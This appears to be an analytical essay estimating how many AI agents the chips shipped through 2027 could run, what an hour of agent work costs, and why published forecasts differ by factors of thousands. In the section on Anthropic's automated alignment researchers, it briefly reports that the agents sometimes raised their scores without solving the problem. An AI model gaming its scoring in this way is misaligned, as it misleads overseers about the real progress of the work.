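A copy that thinks at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, would complete software tasks only 2.4 to 24 times as fast as a person if it needed as many tokens as GPT-5. It would generate 2.4 million tokens an hour, and GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work on these tasks. The same adjustment applies to the 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's essay if that figure refers to the speed of generating text.

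Time spent waiting further reduces the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a programming task takes an hour at human speed, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for tests to run. An agent that thinks 10 times faster finishes in 33 minutes, and one that thinks 50 times faster finishes in just under 31. To go from 10 to 50 times, the company may have to give up four fifths of its copies or more, and it saves only about two and a half minutes on this task. A mathematical proof that needs an hour of thought and no waiting would take 6 minutes at 10 times human speed and a little over 1 minute at 50 times.

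While an agent waits, the chips can work for other agents, so their computing capacity isn't wasted. But the waiting agent's context has to stay in memory or be moved out and brought back later. Waiting for experiments is a bigger problem, because experiments in AI research need their own chips. The scenario allows for this, so its 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster.

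Buyers seem to value speed highly. Erdil compared the speeds at which companies offered open models in 2024 with what each speed would cost them. He could explain their choices only by assuming that the value of a token rises with about the cube of its speed, which means customers would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. This rule can't hold over a wide range, because at Dean's two extremes it would make 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second worth about 1,800 times as much as 440,000 copies at 45. It also describes a market in which a person was often waiting for the answer. A company running agents overnight has less reason to pay for speed, unless each step of the work depends on the one before.

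AI research involves both kinds of work, and Dean assumed that OpenBrain would value speed and the number of copies about equally in 2027. He expected it to favour speed slightly more in 2028, because each additional copy would contribute less and new hardware would make fast copies cheaper.

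## How many agents could the chips shipped through 2027 run?

Dean's forecast covers the AI researchers of a single company. In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI published a broader estimate of how many agents could run on all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the result as tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable models of the time, or billions on cheaper ones. Li and Bye count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, whatever the quality of its work.

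### From memory to agents

Li started with forecasts of how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the industry would ship in those three years, and worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply. A GB300 carries about 288 GB of it. The number of agents then follows from one multiplication:

**agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip**

Memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The processors were not in short supply.

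For the most capable models, Li and Bye report the result in working hours. Agents that run nonstop would work as many hours a week as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Even the low figure exceeds the hours worked by the United States' knowledge workers, who number about 100 million. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 employees with 40-hour weeks, so the estimate is equivalent to about 33 million to 170 million agents.

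Li and Bye also did the calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that costs much less to run. They estimated that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The DeepSeek figure suggests how many chips the estimate assumes. In benchmark results submitted by Nvidia, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents on that model. If Li used a similar rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the range for frontier models would mean one to five agents per chip. Both the chip count and the number of frontier agents per chip are inferences.

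Thirty-three million GB300s could read about 264 million terabytes (TB) per second from memory. That is less than four times the 70 million TB per second that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips shipped between 2022 and the end of 2025. The total had been growing about fourfold every year, so the inferred supply through 2027 would mean a sharp slowdown. A shortage of HBM could cause one, but a conversion based only on the quantity of memory would also miss improvements in its speed. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip reads its memory nearly three times as fast as a GB300, so the same amount of HBM could support more agents in 2027 than in 2025.

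On Li and Bye's figures, a frontier agent needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, but prices suggest a smaller difference. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They guess that half of OpenAI's price was profit margin and that Moonshot sold close to cost, in which case GPT-5.5 cost 3.75 times as much to run. If frontier models needed 3.75 times as much hardware as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run about 500 million frontier agents, three times the top of Li and Bye's range. This suggests that their range could be too low, but doesn't refute it, because the price comparison involves different models and the frontier models of October 2026 may be larger than GPT-5.5.

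The gap may also matter less over time. Epoch AI found that the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If open models continue to need little compute, the chips shipped through 2027 could eventually run billions of agents as capable as the frontier models of October 2026, though newer frontier models would be more capable.

### Why an agent uses so much memory

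A coding agent works in many short turns. It reads a file, changes a line, runs a test and reads the result. Each turn requires all the earlier text as context. If the server keeps that history in the KV cache, it has to process only the new text.

Without a cache, a server would process about a million tokens of input in an average session from Artificial Analysis's recorded coding sessions, although no single prompt exceeds about 131,000. This estimate multiplies about 38 prompts per session by an average of about 27,000 tokens per prompt. The first figure comes from the sample that the company gives to hardware makers, which has 18,997 prompts from 500 sessions, and the second comes from the full set. Tom's Hardware describes a call-centre consultancy that checked its use of the coding tool Claude Code in September 2026 and found that 96% of the input was old conversation.

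A cache saves most of this arithmetic, but it takes up memory for as long as the agent is working. By Emberson and Sevilla's figures, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 GB at half a byte each, and each token of context adds about 35 kilobytes to the cache. A context of 262,000 tokens, the length used in Epoch AI's index of chip performance, therefore takes up about 9.2 GB. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM, so one rack can hold the model and about 2,200 such contexts, or about 30 per chip.

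The rack can't serve that many at a useful speed, because it has to read every active context again for each new token. Its memory has a peak speed of 576 TB per second, but when Emberson and Sevilla fitted their model to tests of real systems, they found that the systems reached only about 30% of the peak. At that rate, the number of agents depends on how fast each one writes:

| Tokens per second for each agent | Memory the rack can read per token | Agents per rack | Agents per chip |
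|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 TB | 890 | 12 |
| 60 | 2.9 TB | 260 | 4 |
| 180 | 1.0 TB | 50 | 0.7 |

Speculative decoding could as much as triple these numbers, while communication delays between chips would lower them. The result is still only a few agents per chip at ordinary speeds, so the inferred range of one to five for frontier models is plausible.

Operators can get around part of the limit. An agent waiting for a test to finish writes nothing, so its context doesn't have to be in HBM. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes systems that move such contexts to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring them back when the agent resumes. An operator whose agents spend half their time waiting could then have roughly twice as many sessions open. But ordinary memory and storage are also scarce, and the memory maker Micron expects both shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according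 to Tom's Hardware.

Better model design could do more. The main part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a fortieth of what Kimi K2.6 needs. If frontier developers can match that without making their models worse, long contexts will limit the number of agents per chip much less, though HBM will still limit how many chips the industry can build.

### How AgentPerf counts agents

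These calculations need to be checked against real machines. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports the first tests designed to count directly how many agents a machine can run. Artificial Analysis had AI agents fix problems in public software projects and recorded every step, for up to 200 turns per session. The benchmark replays these sessions.

After a simulated agent calls a tool, the benchmark pauses it for as long as a real tool might take, typically about a second and at most five. The agent's context must stay available during the pause. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the sessions private so that hardware makers can't tune their systems to those sessions.

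When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Artificial Analysis set three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the slowest, three quarters of requests had to receive at least 20 tokens per second, and 95% had to get their first token within 10 seconds. The other two levels required 60 and 180 tokens per second, with shorter waits for the first token. The test doubled the number of agents until the server missed a target, then narrowed the range to find the largest number it could sustain.

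The main result was the number of agents per megawatt. Many data centres can't get as much electricity as they want, so this number can matter more to a buyer than the number per chip. The power figure covers only the chips and their memory. A real data centre also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so it would run fewer agents per megawatt.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives these figures from Nvidia's results on DeepSeek V4 Pro:

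| Chip | Agents per chip | Agents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 57.5 | 61,400 |
| H200 (previous generation) | 1.4 | 2,600 |

Nvidia claimed in its own announcement that the GB300 could run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt. The comparison probably overstates the newer chip's advantage. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the older chip might have more room for improvement. Better serving software configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro were also appearing almost daily.

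Nvidia's accounts also leave some doubt about how fast the agents run. The company's blog charts the two chips at 20 and 60 tokens per second, but an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's developer site ties the 20-fold claim to the strictest level, 180. If Li and Bye used these results, their 1.9 billion agents would write nine times as much at 180 tokens per second as at 20. The lower speeds seem more likely, because running 57.5 agents per chip at 180 tokens per second would require more than 10,000 tokens per second from each chip. That is about six times what Emberson and Sevilla's figures imply for Kimi K2.6 with prompts of similar length.

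Artificial Analysis has since changed how it presents the benchmark. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it now runs each system with several fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against the speed each agent receives. Buyers can choose their own balance between the two instead of relying on three preset levels. But total throughput now includes input tokens retrieved from the server's cache, so a high figure may mostly reflect agents rereading their own histories.

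### An index for chips nobody has tested

Artificial Analysis can test only the systems it has access to. To estimate what all the world's chips could do, Li developed the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026. Each request in the index has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Li's model accounts for the chip's peak speed, the size and speed of its memory, the links between chips, and the use of low-precision arithmetic.

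In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales to get the 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) mentioned in the first section. The speed of 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, and most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, those chips supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 chips supplied about 14% of the agent capacity.

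Li expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new capacity grew more slowly than total capacity. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, multiplying capacity per chip by eight in Li's model. The next move, to the Rubin generation, multiplies it by only about 2.2.

The GB300 outperforms the H200 by a factor of eight per chip in the index, compared with 41 in AgentPerf. Uneven tuning could explain some of the difference, because the index ignores how mature a chip's software is. The workloads also differ. A large model fills much more of the memory in an H200 server than in a GB300 rack, which may have left the H200 server little room for contexts.

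A real GB300 system running the model Kimi K3 reached only about half its calculated throughput. If the same error applied to every chip, correcting it would halve the totals for both years and any number of agents calculated from the index, but the growth rate would stay the same. Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion avoids this particular weakness because it is based on benchmarks of a real model, although those benchmarks came from well-tuned systems.

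### Will there be a shortage or a glut?

Li and Bye warn that the industry could end up with more agents than customers want. Four months earlier, Emberson and Sevilla argued that a shortage was near. Both articles appeared in a newsletter series in which Epoch AI's staff give their own views rather than the organisation's official position.

Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens per second 3.4 million Blackwell chips, the number sold in large racks by the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic speed. The calculation assumes a rack can read one customer's prompt while it writes another's answer, which keeps both its arithmetic units and its memory busy.

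With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the theoretical output was 36 billion tokens per second. It fell to 20 billion after they adjusted the model to match 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. They also assumed each user needs at least 35 tokens per second, so their totals imply a maximum number of requests per chip. The last column below applies that maximum to the 33 million chips inferred earlier.

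| Length of each prompt | Output of the 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Requests per chip at 35 tokens per second | Requests on 33 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 170 | 5.5 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 | 1.7 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 4 | 140 million |

The middle row is close to Li and Bye's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the last falls within their range for frontier models, even though all three rows describe the same model. Context length can therefore change the answer as much as the choice of model. But the last row is too pessimistic for most agents. Emberson and Sevilla treated each request as a new conversation, so the chips must process a 128,000-token prompt for every 1,000 tokens they write. An agent with a cached history avoids nearly all of that work.

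To estimate demand, Emberson and Sevilla looked at how heavily programmers use AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

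The chips could meet that demand with short or medium-length prompts, but perhaps not with long ones. Total use was rising about 10-fold a year, while Emberson and Sevilla expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. If supply started at the middle row's 6 billion tokens per second and both kept growing at those rates, demand would overtake it in less than five months from a start of 4 billion, or in about three years from a start of 200 million. Their prediction of an early shortage therefore depends on the high estimate of demand or on long contexts.

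The same figures show why Li and Bye worry about a glut. An agent writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. An Apple engineer who spent the full $300 on Claude would keep fewer than two such agents busy, and a Meta employee would use about a third of one. At these rates, the 14 million engineers would keep 5 million to 23 million agents running, fewer than the lowest of Li and Bye's figures for frontier models. One year of tenfold growth would raise that to 50 million to 230 million. Whether there is enough work for the new chips depends largely on how long such rapid growth lasts and whether it spreads beyond software.

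Prices would help balance supply and demand. In a shortage, Emberson and Sevilla expect the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at busy times of day. In a glut, companies could lower prices until customers found uses for the extra agents, but might then struggle to pay for the chips.

### What the count leaves out

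Li and Bye count the agents the hardware could support, and note that slow data-centre construction could delay its use. At Nvidia's 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts for the chips and their memory alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, including power for everything else in the buildings. Many of the chips shipped late in 2027 will not be in use until 2028.

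The headline figures are also based on every chip running agents, with none left for training, experiments or other uses. To estimate the revenue that so many agents would imply, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers, a share they called conservative. That 20% would run about 7 million to 34 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million full-time employees. The low end is well below the hours worked by the 100 million American knowledge workers.

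An agent may also have to wait for a slow test, a person's answer or its next assignment, so Li and Bye's employee figures are upper limits on the hours of useful work.

The figures also don't account for the speed or quality of the agents' work, so they are not counts of human-equivalents. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch's own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

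## How many agents are running now, and what does an hour of their work cost?

The world's chips set an upper limit on how many agents could run. The number actually running depends on what people want done and what they will pay for it, and few companies publish a count.

### Agents counted in 2026

Anthropic published a figure for the number of agents it runs in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figure as about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as over 30,000 across the company. If Mint's narrower wording is right, agents on other internal platforms would add to the total. Neither version includes the agents that Anthropic's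 customers run.

If the 30,000 is an average over day and night, these agents together run for as many hours a week as 126,000 full-time employees work. They probably spend much of that time waiting. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic screens every action its agents take and checked more than a billion decisions in August. If nearly all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. An agent writing 50 tokens per second could produce 4,000 tokens in that time, which is a lot for one step of a programming job. People also supervised the work. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

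Running 30,000 agents takes little of Anthropic's hardware. They would need between 6,000 and 30,000 GB300 chips, at the one to five frontier agents per chip inferred in the previous section. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

OpenAI reported using 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem in 2026. That figure describes one project, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents OpenAI runs on an ordinary day.

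### Converting a token volume into workers

More companies disclose token counts than agent counts. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. These figures are seven-day averages, presumably of tokens per day.

Dividing 7.3 trillion by 240,000, Steinhardt's figure for a day of human thought, gives 30 million workers. But most of those tokens are old text that the agents were rereading, so a better conversion starts with the tokens they wrote:

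- Epoch AI's figures for Meta's token use, given in the previous section, imply that about 4% of tokens are output.
- If OpenRouter's agents have the same share, they write about 290 billion tokens a day.
- GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's eight-hour day of software tasks.
- The agents' output is therefore worth the work of about 37,000 to 365,000 people, each working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

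The output share is the weakest of these assumptions. OpenRouter's data shows only that more than 85% of agent tokens came from cached prompts. If all the rest were output, the top of the range would rise to 1.4 million workers. The rate for GPT-5 may also be wrong for newer models or for other kinds of work. The same method applied to Meta's output gives 11,000 to 106,000 workers, compared with the company's 85,000 employees.

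Growth in token volumes is just as hard to interpret. OpenRouter's agent traffic rose 14-fold between February and August, while human traffic rose 2.8-fold. Cached tokens account for nearly all of the agents' relative growth, so their work may have grown much less. OpenRouter also has to guess which customers are agents from signs such as how often they call tools, and puts some traffic in a mixed category.

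### What Ord found about hourly costs

Dividing what customers spend on agents by what each agent costs gives another estimate of how many are running. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the cost of an hour's work from a chart published by METR. The chart plots the length of software task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate against the amount spent on running it. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so an hour's work in Ord's calculation is work that would take such a person an hour, however quickly the AI finishes it.

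For every model, he found a spending level at which an hour of work was cheapest. Beyond that point, each additional dollar bought a smaller increase in the length of task the model could do. His figures include three models by OpenAI and xAI:

| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | near the longest it can do | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about 45 minutes | $13 |
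| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | at its cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, the longest it can do | $350 |
| Human software engineer | any length | $120 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, nearly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, while an engineer would charge $180. Because o3 fails half of the time at that length, each success costs $1,050 on average, plus the cost of checking which attempts failed.

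Ord warned against relying too heavily on the highest figures. METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older model, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's token use supports his suspicion, since it implies a cost of $1 to $10 per hour of human work.

Ord also found that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects higher spending, and companies will start using agents for long tasks some time after the agents can first do them.

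Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in a published reply. On the longest tasks that the best models could do half the time, their cost relative to a person had not risen from one model to the next. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to human wages than shorter ones, though this comparison leaves out failed attempts, which may have been costly. A more direct test limited what a model could spend on each task. Even with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, or less than $4 an hour at Ord's wage, the length of task that models could do doubled about every three months.

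The reply weakens Ord's claim that rising spending drives METR's trend, but it doesn't contradict his finding that pushing one model to its limit is expensive. That is the cost that matters to a company that wants the longest tasks done now.

### Anthropic's $22 an hour

Anthropic reported on its website that agents it calls automated alignment researchers cost about $22 an hour to run. The agents, all versions of Claude, worked on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. Results are scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

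Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including training the small models in their experiments. There were nine agents, according to Anthropic's technical post on the work.

These are hours of an agent's running time, so the $22 can't be compared directly with Ord's figures. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost about $13,400 at Ord's $120 an hour. The agents cost somewhat more than that in total, although each hour cost less than a fifth as much. The agents got a much better result, but the problem suited them because a program could score every attempt. Their total also leaves out the cost of the people who designed the experiment, and they sometimes found ways to raise their scores without solving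 the problem.

At $22 an hour, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would cost $5.8 billion a year, about a seventh of what the company was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The real cost may be quite different, because most agents don't train models and Anthropic doesn't have to charge itself a profit.

### How costs can fall and rise at the same time

Ord's evidence of rising costs seems to conflict with the rapid fall in the price of AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing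 ever fell.

Other studies also found rapid declines, but at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks in several fields, including software engineering, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It used prices per token, which can exaggerate the decline if the cheaper model needs more tokens to reach the same score.

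All of these studies follow the cost of something AI could already do. Ord looked at the longest tasks each model could manage, which get longer with every new model. In an invented example, suppose that the cost of any given task falls 13-fold a year, and that each year's best model can do tasks four times as long as the last:

| Time the task takes a person | First year | Second year | Third year |
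|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $130 | $10 | $0.77 |
| 4 hours | AI can't do it | $800 | $62 |
| 16 hours | AI can't do it | AI can't do it | $4,800 |

Once AI can do a task, the cost of that task starts to fall. But the cost of the longest task AI can do rises from $130 per hour of human work in the first year to $200 in the second and $300 in the third. *The Price of Progress* describes the same pattern in real benchmarks, where much of the progress required more expensive models.

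These rates also suggest how long a company might wait for a new ability to become affordable. If o3's $350 an hour fell 13-fold a year, it would drop below an engineer's $120 in five months. If it fell fivefold a year, that would take eight months. The wait could be longer for agents, because the price of tasks with long contexts may not fall as fast as the price of answering short benchmark questions.

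### Bojie Li's 6.8 million workers

Estimates that start from revenue depend heavily on the price chosen. In a March 2026 post on 01.me, Bojie Li combined a revenue-based method with two others to estimate how many AI workers the world could support. In his estimate, each worker writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month.

| Starting point | Calculation | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion a year ÷ 12 ÷ $864 per worker a month | 8.7 million |
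| Chips | 3.6 million chips ÷ 8 per server × 15 workers per server | 6.8 million |
| Electricity | 10 gigawatts ÷ 650 watts per worker | 15.4 million |

He concluded that chips were the limiting factor and chose 6.8 million as his estimate.

The revenue method's arithmetic is correct for a model that costs $15 per million output tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6's price, the same $90 billion would pay for 5.2 million workers, and at DeepSeek V3.2's price, 310 million, though he judged that model not capable enough. But the $90 billion appears to include chatbot subscriptions and other sales unrelated to agents. He also treated input tokens as free. If an agent reads 24 tokens for each one it writes, and each input token costs a fiftieth as much as an output token, input adds nearly half to the agent's cost.

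A larger problem with the chip method is that it defines a worker differently from the revenue method. Its 15 workers per server are sessions that the server can sustain all the time, whereas the revenue method counts workers who do 40 hours a week. If the servers ran day and night at the average output he assumed, they could supply the hours of 28 million 40-hour workers, about three times as many as the revenue method gives. The two methods therefore agree only because their definitions differ, and on the same definition chips would not be the limit.

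He also assumed the world had 6 million H200-equivalents. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but has faster memory. The Decoder reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and using that figure would raise the 28 million to about 70 million.

His rate of about two workers per chip is easier to defend. An H200 ran 1.4 agents in the DeepSeek V4 Pro results that Wccftech reported, and a GB300 can probably run only a few agents on the larger models he had in mind.

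The electricity method isn't an independent check, because he seems to have reused the figure of 15 workers per server. Fifteen workers at 650 watts each use 9.75 kilowatts, roughly what an eight-chip server and its cooling need. His 10 gigawatts is also close to Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI hardware. If only 60% of the chips run models for users, as he assumed in the chip method, the electricity would support 9 million workers.

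Li's prices imply that an AI worker costs $4 to $9 an hour on frontier models, or about $18 once a software company has added its own costs and profit. He believed that such a worker could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks doesn't support that, because a worker running at 100 tokens per second writes 360,000 tokens an hour, enough for between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours of human work. Li expected an agent to be no faster than a person at operating ordinary desktop software.

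He also forecast 1.4 billion workers in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. But his yearly figures for chip numbers and efficiency gains, applied to his starting figure, give only about 950 million and 21 billion. He expected each chip to be used more, which could explain part of the difference. The 6.8 million is best read as a rough guide to how much AI work customers' spending could buy in early 2026, not as the most the chips could do.

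### Would customers pay for all the agents?

Li and Bye made the opposite calculation in October 2026, estimating how much revenue would come from the agents that chips shipped through 2027 could run. If 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, frontier agents would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

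Divided among the 7 million to 34 million frontier agents that 20% of the computing power could run, the revenue comes to between $9 and $92 for each hour an agent runs. The low figure assumes the lowest revenue and the most agents, and the high figure assumes the highest revenue and the fewest agents. Anthropic's $22 is well within this range.

If revenue grows fivefold a year and reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2027, it would have been about $40 billion at the end of 2025. To reach Li and Bye's range of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion by the same date, it would have to grow 8- to 11.5-fold a year. Timing could explain part of the gap, because many of the chips won't be in use until 2028. At fivefold growth, revenue would pass $2.6 trillion in the summer of 2028 and $5.3 trillion around the end of that year, but the industry would have shipped more chips by then.

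The comparison also sets the leading developers' earnings against the whole world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they used half of that to serve customers, as OpenAI did, they would be selling 10–15% of the world total. At current prices, that would bring in between $1.3 trillion and $4 trillion, so the lower end is not far from the trend.

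The assumption about prices is more doubtful. A reader objected in a comment on Li and Bye's article that prices had been halving every quarter, close to the 47% quarterly fall that Emberson and Roodman measured. If prices kept falling at the measured rate, about 13-fold a year, the work of an October 2026 frontier agent would be about 25 times cheaper by the end of 2027. The same number of agents would then earn only $105 billion to $215 billion a year.

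Revenue need not fall that far, because the price of an agent can drop without reducing what a chip earns. If better software lets a chip run 25 times as many agents, its owner can charge a twenty-fifth as much for each and earn the same, as long as customers use them all. The owner earns less if competitors push prices down by accepting smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* attributes the decline in prices to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms, so some of it probably reduces earnings per chip. Developers can also use the saved computing power to run more capable models and keep charging about the same price.

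Recent growth gives no sign that earnings per chip are about to collapse. By Li's index, the agent capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the leading developers' revenue was growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, revenue per unit of capacity would rise slightly. But if efficiency gains let the same chips run 25 times as many agents, customers would have to find 25 times as much work for the agents just to keep revenue the same.

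## Why do the estimates differ by factors of thousands?

The table lists the main estimates from the previous sections, oldest first. The last column gives each author's own result in its original unit.

| Author and date | Year or model | Compute pool | Cost of one worker | Speed | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | AI of about 2036 | computers that trained it | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | human | copies running for a year | 317 million |
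| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4 | training chips | 10¹² FLOP per token | 10 tokens per second | instances | 300,000 |
| Davidson, 2023 | imagined GPT-6 | training chips | 10¹⁴ FLOP per token | 10 tokens per second | instances, each matching a researcher | 30 million |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train | 10% of that year's computing | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | human | AGIs | 3 trillion |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 2030 | computation used in training | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token | 500 tokens per minute | years of work | 1.8 million |
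| devrandom, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 24,000 H100s | 1/50 of an H100 | 40 tokens per second | instances | 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 | half of one company's chips | 18 cents an hour | 100 tokens per minute | human researchers | 100 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | about 2027 | training chips | not stated | 10–100 times human | instances | millions |
| Dean, 2025 | end of 2027 | 6% of one company's chips | 1/100 of a custom chip | 50 times human | copies | 1 million |
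| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI's inference chips | about 2.7 million tokens a day | human, 8 hours a day | digital workers | 7 million |
| 01.me, 2026 | early 2026 | 60% of the world's AI chips | about half a chip | 100 tokens per second | AI workers | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | frontier models | chips shipped 2025–2027 | 1/5 to 1 GB300 (inferred) | not stated | agents | 33–170 million |
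| Li and Bye, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | chips shipped 2025–2027 | about 1/57 of a GB300 (inferred) | not stated | agents | 1.9 billion |

Davidson offered his figure of 3 trillion as a conditional example. Even without it, the largest count is about 6,000 times the smallest. But the rows count different things. One of Dean's copies writes 17 times as much text as one of devrandom's, and Steinhardt's 1.8 million is a number of years.

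### Converting to a common unit

The simplest common unit for estimates based on language models is total tokens generated per second. Dividing that total by a rate of human thought gives the equivalent number of people working around the clock.

Dean's million copies produce 500 words per second each, or 500 million in total. He assumed that a person thinks at 10 words per second, which makes the copies equal to 50 million people. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, which is 1.25 words per second. At that rate, the same copies equal 400 million people.

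| Estimate | Author's result | Tokens per second | People at 10 words per second | People at 1.25 words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 3 million | 225,000 | 1.8 million |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 30 million | 300 million | 22.5 million | 180 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 139 million | 10 million | 83 million |
| Dean | 1 million | 667 million | 50 million | 400 million |
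| Denain and colleagues | 7 million | 220 million | 16 million | 132 million |
| 01.me | 6.8 million | 680 million | 51 million | 408 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33–170 million | 0.7–3.4 billion | 50–255 million | 0.4–2 billion |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 2.9 billion | 23 billion |

Five of these estimates have token totals within a factor of five of each other, even though their results range from 1 million to 100 million. They are Davidson's estimate for GPT-6 and the estimates from Aschenbrenner, Dean, Denain and 01.me. Dean's has the smallest result but almost the largest token total, while Aschenbrenner's has the largest result and the smallest token total. The agreement in token totals is partly luck, because the five estimates describe different years, models and pools of chips.

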